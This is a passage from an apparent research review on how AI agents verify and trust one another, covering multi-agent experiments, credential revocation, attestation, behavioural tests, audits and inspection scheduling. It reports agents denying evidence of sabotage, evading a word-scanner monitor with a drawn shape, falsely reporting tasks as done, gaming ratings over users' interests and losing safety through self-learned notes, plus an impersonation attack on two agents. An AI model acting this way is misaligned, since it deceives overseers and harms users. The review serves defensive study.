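Later, one agent's confident denial weakened the group's trust in an accurate record. Kozobarich reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the public chat that it was a saboteur. When Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out, Sonnet 4.5 denied it, and kept denying it after Claude Opus 4.6 produced timestamped logs. It insisted that the others had confused its private memory with the chat. Some agents could not find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologised for spreading unverified information.

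Such mistakes can outlast the game. The agents also excluded a colleague whose software had failed. A staff member confirmed the next day that the failure was genuine, but the agents stood by their vote, and one recorded in its memory that the colleague had falsely claimed technical problems. Each later session of that agent would begin with this false accusation and no record that anyone had disproved it.

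The agents did much better when they checked the work instead of judging one another. They scanned new code for suspicious words and reviewed one another's changes, and only two egg references got through. But a check that stays the same gives saboteurs who keep trying time to find a way around it. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 each succeeded only after an earlier failure, and Opus 4.6 did it by drawing an egg shape, which a word scanner could not detect.

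A controlled experiment supports the impression that agents give in to a group. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) studied what they called the Mandela effect, after the many people who wrongly remember that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. They asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone, then joined a conversation in which scripted agents all argued for the same wrong answer. To imitate long-term memory, they also had the model condense the conversation into a summary of its beliefs and answer again later using only that summary.

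The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after a conversation with agents that had no special roles.

| Model | During the conversation | Later, from its own summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% |

Every model gave up some correct answers, and larger models were not always more resistant. Summarising reduced the effect in 12 of the 13 models, although the events in the Village might suggest that it always reinforces a false belief. The error nearly disappeared in GPT-5 but mostly remained in Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the experiment included only one summary, after which the model answered alone. Agents in the Village rewrite their memories repeatedly, and each time they return to colleagues who may share the mistake.

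Greater scepticism helps agents resist false claims, but too much makes them distrust correct ones. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to settle on its own answer first and to justify any departure from it, the share of correct answers it gave up fell from 46% to 18%. A Llama model they trained only on examples of resisting false claims became so distrustful that it abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers even when the other agents were right. Including examples of good advice in the training reduced this figure to 1.1% and kept most of the resistance. An agent that relies on witnesses needs this balance, because if it ignored everyone, it would also miss the reports that warn of rare failures.

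The main limitation is that the group was scripted to be unanimous and wrong. Real agents disagree and sometimes offer evidence that others can check. The figures therefore measure how easily a model gives in under pressure, not how often a working group will form a false memory.

### How agents tried to build trust themselves

The agents in *OpenLife* encountered strangers on the open internet. The project gave six agents persistent memories, accounts on online services and a limited budget. Their only assigned task was to keep themselves running. They ran on four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including a small one on a local computer. The published account covers about twelve weeks, ending in mid-June 2026.

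The agents became more careful after making mistakes. One agent, liv, received an unsolicited email with a key for an online service and used it to run a command before checking the sender. Another, sami, built a small game largely because a stranger on a forum had asked for one. Neither incident did serious harm. Afterwards, the agents began to keep a trust level for each contact and to check what a contact had delivered instead of relying on its claims.

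The agents also shared what they learned. When one exposed a fraudulent marketplace for odd jobs, it warned the others, so they did not have to discover the fraud themselves. Buyers hope to get the same benefit from witnesses. Relying on the warning was relatively safe here because the six agents had known one another for weeks and had little reason to lie about a stranger.

They then tried to solve the harder problem of telling a genuine, continuing agent from a person prompting a model and posing as one. Sami proposed three kinds of proof, and the others adopted them. An agent had to pass an automated authentication test, show a continuous record of running on its own budget, and collect signatures from established agents that recognised it as the same peer as before. The agents signed *hashes* of one another's memories. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change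 to the file produces a different code.

Such a signature can show that someone has altered a memory since a peer signed it, but not that the memory was true. The agents in the Village could have signed a memory of Heifer's endorsement as easily as a true one. Peer recognition also works less well in a large open system, where one party can create fifty names and have them sign for one another.

Another protocol required the group to agree that the computer hosting an agent had failed before an encrypted copy of the agent could start elsewhere. This would prevent two copies from running at once, provided the group was right about the failure. In the sabotage game, a unanimous vote excluded an innocent agent, so a signal from the computer itself would be better evidence of failure than a vote.

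The researchers also measured how easily they could tell the six agents apart by the content of their writing. In work the agents did on their own, the differences grew from almost nothing in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above the starting level. In their group chat, the agents remained hard to tell apart. A partner that knew them only from the chat would have missed most of this divergence.

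Humans helped the agents a great deal. They created accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for, and a seventh agent altered the code under human supervision. No agent earned enough to survive, so from 9 May each received 15 dollars a day. The researchers kept adding software during the run. In late April, they replaced an instruction not to pursue self-preservation, resources or power with a statement telling the agents that they were artificial life.

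The researchers also did not hide the study's purpose from the agents, and several agents discussed the research and suggested changes to it. Their interest in proving their continuity may therefore come partly from what they had read about themselves. *OpenLife* does not report how often a trust level changed a decision or a signature exposed an impostor. The project is good evidence that AI agents can invent such institutions with human help, but it does not measure whether they made anyone safer.

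### Does experience make agents worse?

Neither field project measured whether its agents became less reliable with age. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives figures for such a decline, but they are projections from a simulation. Rath modelled 847 workflows in office automation, finance and compliance, each with 5 to 1,847 interactions, meant to represent 3 to 18 months of work. The task success rate was 87.3% in the stable simulated systems and 42% lower, at 50.6%, in those that drifted.

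The 42% drop in performance comes from a simulation whose assumptions determined how fast the agents declined, so it doesn't show that real teams lose that much over time. The figure also compares only systems at the two extremes of a stability index. That comparison is partly circular, because the index counts human interventions and disagreements between agents, and systems with a low score were bound to look bad on those measures. Rath's discussion of limitations refers to financial services data as if it came from real companies, but the method section describes simulated workflows throughout.

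The index may still help an operator decide what to watch. It combines 12 measures, including whether an agent gives similar answers to equivalent questions, uses the same tools in the same order and keeps to its role. In the simulation, the best single remedy was repeatedly showing agents examples of their early work, which reduced drift by 70%. An operator would have to test the remedy on real agents before relying on it, because Rath built the drift into the simulation.

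*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how agents change as they learn from their own experience, though it mostly studied them one at a time and not in groups. One programming agent worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had these notes but only 54.4% with them, although nobody had changed the model or attacked its memory.

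The agent collected its notes to solve more problems, but the harm appeared in a different kind of request, so a buyer that scored only the agent's ordinary work would not have noticed it. A seller could likewise clean addresses better every month while becoming more willing to give a customer file to anyone who asked.

The decline can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues followed an agent through 100 rounds of a simulated customer service job, testing it with ten requests after every ten rounds. The agent behaved safely until, between rounds 50 and 60, it approved an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds bring good ratings, and its safety collapsed at the round-60 test. This was one run with simulated customers, so the timing means little, but the same thing could plausibly happen wherever agents learn from feedback. A reputation system can then damage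 the behaviour it is meant to measure, especially if inflated ratings reward almost anything.

The effect appeared across multiple runs and models. In 40 prepared cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, seven leading models behaved safely every time when they had no memory of past jobs. When they could see past successes, models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that served the rating instead of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. The researchers wrote these histories to contain a tempting shortcut, so the percentage does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary work. The comparison between the two conditions does show that the memory caused the change.

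When a model retrained itself on tasks it had generated, its safety score fell more gradually, over 200 training steps. The test closest to a team involved a process with several parts. A program spent 20 rounds improving how an AI system solved coding problems, and arrived at a harmless-looking design that made three separate attempts and combined them into one answer. The system's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the last step preferred the most detailed attempt, which could also be the most dangerous.

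Simple remedies recovered only part of the lost safety. When Shao and colleagues told the programming agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. In the 40 cases, the same advice reduced unsafe actions from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. Experience can thus make a seller more skilled but less safe, so a long record of good files is evidence only of its skill.

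### Cooperation across generations

An older system may also contain successors that learned from earlier agents. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment on this, now mainly of historical interest because its models are obsolete. Groups of 12 agents played a game in which each began with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, half of the agents could give units to a partner, who received twice the amount. No two agents were paired twice, so a donor could expect a reward only from others who had heard of its generosity. The donor could see how generous its partner had been in the previous round, and how generous that partner's own recipient had been before that, up to three steps back.

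After each game, the richest six agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined the next game, for ten generations in all. Small differences in generosity had large effects because the gains compounded. The average player would end with about 19 units if every donor gave a tenth of its units each time, about 394 if every donor gave half, and 30,720 if every donor gave everything.

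Each model played five series of ten generations. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three series and failed to develop in two. With GPT-4o, it declined slightly in all five. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it sometimes rose and then fell sharply. In the three successful Claude series, the first generation gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its units, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs a minimum of initial generosity. That is possible, but with only five series, the three successes would have had the three highest starting values one time in ten even if the start did not matter.

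Information about past conduct clearly helped agents cooperate. When donors could see only one step back instead of three, cooperation grew less with Claude and not at all with Gemini. The option to punish had mixed effects. Claude agents became richer when they could pay to take units from a partner, although they almost never did. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. A penalty that supports trust in one group can therefore make another poorer under the same rules.

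With this design, cooperation could have grown because generous agents survived more often, or because new Claude agents tended to write more generous strategies regardless of what they read. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this ambiguity in a different setting by adding a comparison in which success does not affect which agents survive. Its agents also do not know the rules of their market, so they cannot plan how to get selected.

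Another objection, from *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), is that the game had a fixed end, so cooperation was not an equilibrium, and that every agent drew on the same central record of past conduct. The fixed end matters less because the agents didn't know the number of rounds, but the central record is a real difference from an open market. Later researchers replaced the central record with gossip. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) reports that self-interested AI agents in an experiment by Zhu and colleagues sustained cooperation when each read the others' messages about past conduct before deciding. This extends the earlier result more than it replicates it. It also assumes that the gossip is informative, which the agents in the AI Village often failed to ensure.

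All 12 agents in each of Vallinder and Hughes's groups ran on the same model, whereas an open market would contain different models, with new ones arriving at different times. Cooperation is also not always good for the people the agents represent. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents working for rival firms could cooperate to fix prices. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that cooperating agents can act against their principals' wishes.

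## What can agents verify about one another, and when does a check go out of date?

The main ways agents can check one another are signed credentials, attestation of the running software, behavioural tests, formal proofs and audits of action logs. Every check, like the memory signatures in *OpenLife*, establishes a particular fact about an agent at a particular time, and it goes out of date when that fact changes.

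### Signed credentials and delegated authority

A credential is a statement that an issuer signs with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes credentials that people use to give an AI agent part of their own authority. Each contains the agent's identity, its permissions and the context in which they apply, information about the user, and the signature.

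Suppose the mail-order company keeps its customer file with a storage provider and wants its seller's agent to fetch it. The company issues a credential, the agent presents it, and the provider checks the signature, the dates and the permitted action. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, recommends that such a credential name both the party that delegated the authority and the agent that received it. Many agents act under their user's identity, so nobody can tell afterwards which of the two did what.

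If the seller passes the Japanese addresses to a specialist agent, the seller can derive a second credential that covers only those rows. Some credential formats let the seller do this without contacting the company, and the provider can still verify the whole chain back to the company's signature.

According to *Provable Authority* (2026), a credential's signature and expiry date show that the issuer made it, that nobody has altered it and that its dates are still valid. Neither shows whether the issuer has since revoked it. A genuine credential can also permit more than the principal intended. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service then correctly validates the credential and lets the agent write to Bob.

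Many events can make a credential unsafe before it expires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes revoking it when the agent's model or instructions change, when hostile text gets into its memory, when a key leaks or when the task ends. If the agent gains a tool or starts delegating work, its owner should approve its permissions again. For example, an agent that could only read a calendar becomes much more dangerous once it can also make payments.

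### What happens after a revocation

Suppose the company issues the credential on 1 June and it expires on 30 June. On 10 June, the company learns that a thief has copied the agent's key, and it revokes the credential. If the storage provider checks only the signature and dates, it will accept the thief's requests for another 20 days.

The provider could ask the company before each use whether the credential is still valid. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers the added delay acceptable in most cases. The provider must also decide what to do if it gets no answer. If it refuses the request, a network failure will stop honest agents, but if it accepts, the thief can get around the check by blocking the provider's question to the company.

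An agent can do a lot of harm between the time its credential is revoked and the time others stop accepting it. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates the maximum number of unauthorised requests as the agent's request rate multiplied by the length of this gap. If a credential lasts 60 seconds, a person who makes one request a second can make at most 60 after the revocation, while an agent that makes 100 a second can make up to 6,000. If the issuer notifies everyone immediately but the message takes five seconds to arrive, the agent can still make up to 500.

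Parakhin's remedy, which South also suggests, is to limit how many times an agent can use a credential. If the agent must return to the issuer after every 50 requests, it can make at most 50 unauthorised requests, however quickly it sends them. Parakhin puts the overhead of the extra checks at 2–10%. These figures come from a simulation that reproduces the formulas, so they don't show how a real network would behave.

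A credential with a limited number of uses also needs an expiry date, because at one request a month, 50 uses would last more than four years. The limit applies to each credential separately, so ten helpers with 50 uses each could make 500 requests. A limit hardly helps if a single request can copy the whole customer file.

Revoking authorization may not stop work that has already begun. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that cancels a task, revokes its credential and detects that the local program has exited. But another company's queue has already accepted a message from the task, and a remote worker can still act on it. In both MCP, a widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools, and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, cancellation is a request and does not guarantee that the work has stopped. Shutting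 down the remote worker may also be wrong, because it may be doing work for another customer whose permission is still valid.

In Zhu and Wang's solution, every service that could act on the old permission installs a barrier against it and reports what it had accepted beforehand. The controller declares the permission no longer in effect only if all the reports agree and account for every message in transit. If a report is missing, the result is "indeterminate", however long the controller waits. Their system gave the expected result in all 17 test cases, but it needs the cooperation of every service involved. A service that reveals nothing about its queue cannot give the necessary assurance. No protocol can recall a customer file that has already reached someone else.

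Long chains of delegation across several companies are harder still. South calls revocation in these chains largely unsolved, because a seller that narrows credentials offline may have passed them to agents the original issuer doesn't know about.

### How long should a credential last?

A short credential lifetime limits the damage from a stolen key even if nobody learns that the credential was revoked. If theft is equally likely at any point in the credential's lifetime, the thief can use the key for half the lifetime on average. The table assumes that partners never learn of the revocation and that each agent renews its credential only when it expires.

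| Lifetime | Average time a thief can use the key | Renewals a day for a million agents |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 199 days | 2,500 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 11,000 |
| 47 days | 23.5 days | 21,000 |
| 160 hours | 80 hours | 150,000 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 288 million |

Halving the exposure doubles the number of renewals. Suppose each renewal costs *c*, thefts happen *r* times a year, and each day of exposure costs *h*. With a lifetime of *L* days, the yearly cost is

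365*c*/*L* + *rhL*/2,

which is lowest when *L* = √(730*c*/(*rh*)). If a theft happens once in ten years and costs $1,000 a day, an automatic renewal at one cent makes the best lifetime about six and a half hours. If an employee has to spend $20 worth of time on each renewal, the best lifetime is 12 days. The formula leaves out the cost of a failed renewal, which could stop an honest agent in the middle of a job.

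Websites prove their identity with certificates, which link a domain name to a key. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a rule change adopted by certificate issuers and browser makers, cuts the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47 in steps between March 2026 and March 2029. The Forum chose shorter lifetimes because a certificate is more likely to be wrong the older it gets. It did not want to rely on revocation alone, because status checks can be slow or fail and issuers do not always revoke bad certificates on time.

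Automated renewal made shorter certificate lifetimes practical. Let's Encrypt explains in *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* that it chose 90 days in 2015 because that was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand. It will reduce its maximum lifetime to 45 days by February 2028. It also offers 160-hour certificates, but McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, says they will remain optional for now because not every site has automated its renewals.

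Frequent renewal helps only if the issuer checks the facts again each time. Otherwise, a new credential may rest on old evidence. The Forum's ballot therefore also reduces how long an issuer may reuse its check that an applicant controls a domain, from 398 days to 10.

Reid and colleagues note that credentials that expire quickly do not suit persistent agents well. If a credential lasted five minutes, an agent on a month-long job would have to contact its issuer thousands of times. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* favours a stable identity record with narrow permissions that expire quickly. The agent's partners can then keep recognising it, while its permission to fetch a file expires after each job.

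Under *Provable Authority*, a partner judges whether a credential is fresh enough when it relies on it, and each item has its own age limit depending on the risk. The storage provider might accept a day-old status report before releasing a list of street names but ask for a new one before releasing bank details. The partner also needs a new check after events such as a change of owner, however recent the last one was.

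### Attestation of the running software

A credential identifies an agent but may not show what software the agent is running. Hardware attestation can show this if the seller uses a processor with a protected area for programs. When the program starts, the processor calculates a hash of the program's code. The buyer sends a random number, and the processor signs the number and the hash with a key that only the processor holds. The buyer then checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with that of a version it has approved. The random number prevents the seller from replaying an old answer.

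This establishes that a genuine chip had loaded the approved code when it answered. It is strong evidence against the secret switches to cheaper models described earlier, provided the model runs inside the protected area. If the program sends each file to a model on another server, the hash covers only the program, not the model. The buyer must also make sure its file goes to the machine that answered.

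The code may still be bad at cleaning addresses. An agent can also change while its code stays the same, because it reads new instructions and notes as it works. The notes that made Shao and colleagues' programming agent less safe would not have changed an attestation of its model.

A machine needs a new attestation after an update, a restart, or the discovery of a flaw in its chip. Such a flaw can cast doubt on every machine of that type at once, even if no seller has changed anything.

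### Behavioural tests

A buyer can test a seller by sending it files whose correct results the buyer already knows and counting the errors. This shows how often that version of the seller succeeded on that kind of file. If the buyer chooses the test files at random from its ordinary work, it can also estimate the seller's success rate on the rest of that work.

A test cannot show how the seller will behave in conditions the test did not include. Suppose one seller always keeps files confidential, and another does so unless a file contains more than 10,000 bank accounts. If every test file has 200 accounts, the two sellers produce identical results, so the buyer can't tell them apart however many tests it runs. Testing on a random sample of real files helps only if the sample is likely to include a file large enough to trigger the leak. If one real file in 10,000 is that large, a random sample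 of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of including none.

The problem is worse if the seller has a reason to hide something. Reid and colleagues point out that one example is enough to show that an agent has an ability, but showing that it lacks the ability would mean testing every possibility on an agent that may be hiding it. An agent may also behave well in a test and differently when real money is at stake. The buyer can make the test look like ordinary work, but it cannot make stealing as tempting as it would be in a real job without putting something valuable at risk.

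A new version makes the results out of date, and so do new tasks, new competitors or a published copy of the test.

### Formal proof

A proof can cover every case, including untested ones. It describes a component mathematically, states the property the component should have and derives that property in steps that a program can check. Zhou and Zhang give the example of LLMbda, a system that labels private data and tracks those labels through an agent's conversations and the code it generates. A machine-checked proof establishes a limit on how much a change in the protected data can affect what an outsider observes.

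The result holds within LLMbda's mathematical model, so it applies to a real program only if the program matches the model. If someone labels a customer's address as public, the proof does not protect it. The proven property must also be the one users care about. A proof that private data stays private does not show that the agent corrects misspelt street names properly.

The proof never goes out of date, but its assumptions can. Suppose a seller has proved that customer addresses never leave its system, assuming that its postcode tool looks everything up locally. The tool's developer then changes it to send each address to an outside service. Zhou and Zhang warn that a tool's name and inputs can stay the same after such a change, so the seller may not find out. They propose that each tool come with a description of the data it may send and the changes it may make. A program could compare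 this description with the permissions before each call, but someone would have to update the description whenever the tool changed.

### Audits of action logs

An audit examines what an agent has done. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that records every model call, tool use, safety decision and delegation. The entries form a tree, so an operator can trace a mistaken fact in the agent's memory back to the step that created it. In a 23-day trial with one agent and one operator, the system recorded 24,035 log entries. The trial is evidence that keeping such records is practical, but it was too small to show that they make agents more reliable.

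An outside buyer also needs to know that the operator has not edited the log. One way to show this is to include in each entry a hash of the previous entry. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to change every later one, and a buyer that saved a recent hash will notice. Reid and colleagues recommend that each company sign the part of the log that covers its own agents. The signature prevents the company from later denying its own account, though it does not prove that an action happened.

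Companies could also store these records on a blockchain, but a blockchain can preserve an invented postcode as reliably as a real one. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that a blockchain cannot determine whether an agent's reasoning is correct or the information it found is true.

The best source for a log is the system that carried out the action. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and control of their own computers. Several agents reported completing a task when the state of the computer contradicted their reports. An auditor who read only those reports would have missed the failures.

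A log remains evidence about the period it covers, but not about what the agent did after the last entry. It also becomes incomplete when the agent gains a tool or communication channel that the logging system does not monitor.

### Safe parts in an unsafe system

Even if every agent passes its own checks, the group may break a rule. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises the purchase of one item. The user's agent delegates the job to two others and permits each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, and the user ends up with two items. A single agent can also buy twice if its first order goes through but the confirmation gets lost and it orders again.

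The remedy is to check a shared total. Before buying, an agent must reserve the item in a common record. The check and the reservation must happen in one indivisible step so that two agents cannot both claim the last item. Checking each agent's credential more often would not help, because both credentials are valid.

Testing every combination of agents soon becomes impractical. Forty agents form 780 pairs, and one newcomer adds 40 more, not counting larger groups. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies in a common marketplace test their agents together in a shared environment. On the open internet, nobody knows in advance which agents will meet, so a buyer can only test its own agent against a range of plausible partners.

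### When two checks are really one

A second check helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong. *Agents of Chaos* describes two agents, Doug and Mira, that overlooked this. They shared an owner, Andy, and talked to him on the chat service Discord. A researcher posing as Andy emailed both agents from his own address. He wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts and asked them to stop listening to the "fake Andy".

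Both agents correctly refused and asked on Discord whether they were still talking to Andy. The account said yes, and they accepted this as proof, although a thief who controlled the account would have given the same answer. They also compared their conclusions, and one of them praised the "good redundancy", but their agreement added no evidence because both had relied on the same account.

Bayes' rule shows how little they learned. Suppose there was a 1% chance that someone had stolen the account. The real Andy and a thief would both confirm their identity, so the chance is still 1% after the reply, whether one agent asks or a hundred do. Now suppose the agents call a phone number that Andy registered months earlier, and that someone who stole the Discord account would have only a 5% chance of controlling the phone as well. If the person who answers confirms that the account is safe, the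 chance of a theft falls to

0.01 × 0.05/(0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99) ≈ 0.05%.

Calling the same number again would not lower it further.

The researcher also offered other evidence, including photographs. Doug rejected it, reasoning that the sender should not choose what counts as proof. That was sensible, but a real owner who had lost his accounts would have had no way to regain control. The owner and the agent should therefore agree on a second channel when they first set up the credential.

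The same two agents helped each other more when each had something of its own to report. A researcher had separately asked both to move a file. Mira complied and Doug refused. When they exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the request resembled an attempt to explore their computers, and they agreed to be more careful. Mira could learn from the warning because Doug had recognised a pattern that Mira had missed.

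Certificates from three marketplaces are little better evidence than one if all three marketplaces copied the result of the same test. A buyer can look for this problem by asking which single failure, such as a stolen account or a careless tester, would make all of its checks wrong at once.

### Who may vouch for an agent?

A central registry is the simplest arrangement. It can give each agent one identity and keep its status, including any revocation, in one place where others can look it up. But everyone depends on the registry's operator, which could exclude a competitor. Being listed also does not make an agent trustworthy. South points out that an agent that finds a new service in a public catalogue has no earlier relationship with it, and suggests that the agent pause and ask its user for approval through a trusted device.

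When several authorities can vouch for the same seller, buyers don't have to depend on one operator, but the risk of fraud depends on how many authorities a buyer requires. Suppose there are five authorities, each with a 2% chance of being corrupt. If a buyer accepts a seller that any one of them vouches for, there is about a 10% chance that at least one authority is corrupt and could admit a fraud. If the buyer requires two, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.4%. These figures hold only if the authorities fail independently. Requiring two also means that honest sellers have to pay for two examinations.

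Peers can vouch for an agent without permission, and they may know more about its recent work than an office that examined it a year ago. An agent can also hold its own keys and prove to a peer that it is the same agent as before. A weakness of relying on peers is that one peer may have many names. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could connect more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people, or 88 agents per person.

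These arrangements can be combined based on what each party can know. A registry or a group of authorities can establish who owns an agent and whether its credential is still valid, while former customers can report on its work. The buyer would then count references by owner instead of by name.

### Narrow agents or shared governance

Companies have to decide how to deal with strangers before such arrangements exist. Reid and colleagues describe two very different designs for agents in open environments, where no common authority governs the participants. A company that does not want to stay out altogether can limit what its agent can do, or it can give the agent wide powers and join a system of shared governance.

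Narrowing what an agent may do works without anyone else's cooperation. If the mail-order company's agent can send a stranger at most 200 addresses without names and pay at most $50, the company knows the most it can lose in one deal, even if the stranger's credentials are false. Reid and colleagues recommend a short list of permitted tools, tightly defined goals, fixed formats for exchanges and tests in which people attack the agent. This design suits repetitive work such as claims processing and customer service. The drawback is that the agent cannot take on a job or use a service that its owner did not foresee.

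Shared governance would let an agent with broader abilities look for new partners and check them. Reid and colleagues call it *polycentric* because several independent authorities would operate side by side. The agent would connect to common services for identity and reputation, find others that follow the same standards and verify that they do. These services could discover that fifty sellers have one owner or tell every possible partner that a key has been stolen, which no company can do on its own. Reid and colleagues add that building the services now would cost much less than adding them once large numbers of agents already work in other ways.

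These services are immature, participation is voluntary, and agents may attack or manipulate the systems meant to check them. Reid and colleagues therefore advise companies to treat every counterparty as untrusted even after joining. When valuable data is involved, it is safer today for a company to narrow its own agents. The company can still give them standard credentials, which takes little effort and helps shared governance develop. If every company only narrowed its own agents, nobody would build the common services.

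Standards in late 2026 cover some of what agents need to verify one another. Zhou and Zhang's November survey finds that MCP and A2A standardise how agents identify themselves and request broad permissions, but not how to limit a permission to one operation. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure login, calls for verifiable identity, defined limits and authority that a person can withdraw at any time. He mentions Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as contributions for purchases.

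Outside payments, standards work is still fragmented. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) cites separate internet drafts on agent certificates, agent identity, delegated authorisation, receipts for delegation and the revocation of all of a user's tokens at once. A draft is a proposal that anyone can submit, and two companies that follow different drafts may be unable to check each other's agents. A company can already prove fairly easily that it issued a credential, but getting every partner to stop accepting it is much harder.

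## How often should an agent re-check a partner it already trusts?

A buyer cannot test its seller once and rely on the result for years, because every check goes out of date. Trust is useful because it lets the buyer skip further checks, but a buyer that skips them may keep trusting a seller that has become unreliable.

### Weighing checks against damage

Suppose the mail-order company now sends its seller a file every day, and a thorough check costs *c* = $10. Each day there is a chance *h* = 0.005 that the seller changes for the worse without the buyer noticing. Its bad files then do *d* = $40 of damage a day until a check reveals the change. The trade-off is the same one that sets the best lifetime for a credential. If the buyer checks every *T* days, the checks cost *c*/*T* a day and a bad change lasts *T*/2 days on average, so the average daily cost is about

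*c*/*T* + *dhT*/2.

The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, at

*T* = √(2*c*/(*dh*)).

In this example, *T* is 10 days, and checks and damage each cost $1 a day. The formula is an approximation that works when *T* is much shorter than the usual time between changes, which is 200 days here. It also ignores what the buyer learns from ordinary dealings, so a buyer that can recognise most bad files by itself can wait longer between checks.

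Engineers have long studied this problem for machines whose failures only an inspection can reveal. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes a rule for a failure rate *h* that varies over time, which is to make √(*dh*/(2*c*)) checks per day, using the current *h*. If a bad change is four times as likely in the month after a seller updates its model, the buyer should check twice as often during that month.

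They also cover checks that sometimes miss a failure. If a check finds a bad change only half the time, the best interval in the example falls from 10 days to about 6, and the total cost rises from $2 to about $3.50 a day. This assumes a second check may find what the first one missed. If the buyer's test can never detect invented postcodes, repeating it will not help.

### When the buyer doesn't know the risk

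Small errors in *h* do little harm. If the buyer thinks changes are four times rarer than they are, it will check every 20 days and pay $2.50 a day instead of $2. If it thinks they are 100 times rarer, it will check every 100 days and pay about $10 a day.

The buyer can also learn *h* from experience. Suppose it starts as if it had seen one change in 200 days. After *t* more days without a change, its estimate of *h* is 1/(200 + *t*), and the best interval between checks is √((200 + *t*)/2) days. The interval grows from 10 days at the start to 20 after 600 days and 32 after five years. By then the expected cost has fallen to about $0.63 a day.

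The saving depends on the risk staying constant. If the seller's supplier starts releasing updates more often in the sixth year and *h* returns to 0.005, a buyer that still checks every 32 days will pay $3.50 a day. The average bad change will do about $640 of damage before the buyer finds it, instead of $200.

A buyer that knows nothing about the risk can still limit its loss from any one change. If it can tolerate a loss of $800, it should check at least every 20 days, however good the seller's record is. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* derives a schedule that minimizes the worst-case loss when the probability of failure is unknown.

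### When the partner can predict the check

A fixed schedule is a poor choice if the seller can work it out. Viscolani (1992), in *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity*, describes a taxpayer who evades tax, resumes paying just before each inspection and leaves no trace of the evasion. Similarly, a seller that knows the buyer checks every tenth file can do careless work on the other nine indefinitely. That would cost the buyer $36 a day in damage.

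Random timing prevents this. Suppose the buyer checks each file with the same small probability, so that the average gap between checks is *m* days. The seller cannot tell when a check is near. But the average wait from any moment until the next check rises from *m*/2 to *m* days, because some gaps are very long. The daily cost becomes *c*/*m* + *dhm*, which is lowest at *m* = √(*c*/(*dh*)), or about 7 days. This matches Viscolani's result for a constant failure rate.

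If changes happen by accident, random checks cost the buyer $2.83 a day, compared with $2 for fixed ones. The extra $0.83 protects the buyer against a seller that times its carelessness to avoid checks. With random checks, such a seller would deliver about seven careless files, on average, before a check caught one, and do about $283 of damage.

Surprise also helps, though less, when cheating leaves lasting evidence. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, considers a plant, such as a nuclear facility, with one inspection at the end of the year and one more during it. If the operator knows that the extra inspection comes in the middle of the year, it can start diverting material at the beginning of the year or just after that inspection, and go undetected for half a year. With the best random timing, the expected delay before detection is at most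 1/*e* of a year, or about 134 days, instead of 183.

Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, explain why neither the inspector nor the operator can settle on a fixed date. The operator would start a violation just after a predictable inspection, and if the violation always started on the same day, the inspector would come just after that. Their model also allows for inspections that miss violations. If an inspection misses half of them and never raises a false alarm, their formula gives an expected delay of about 221 days before detection.

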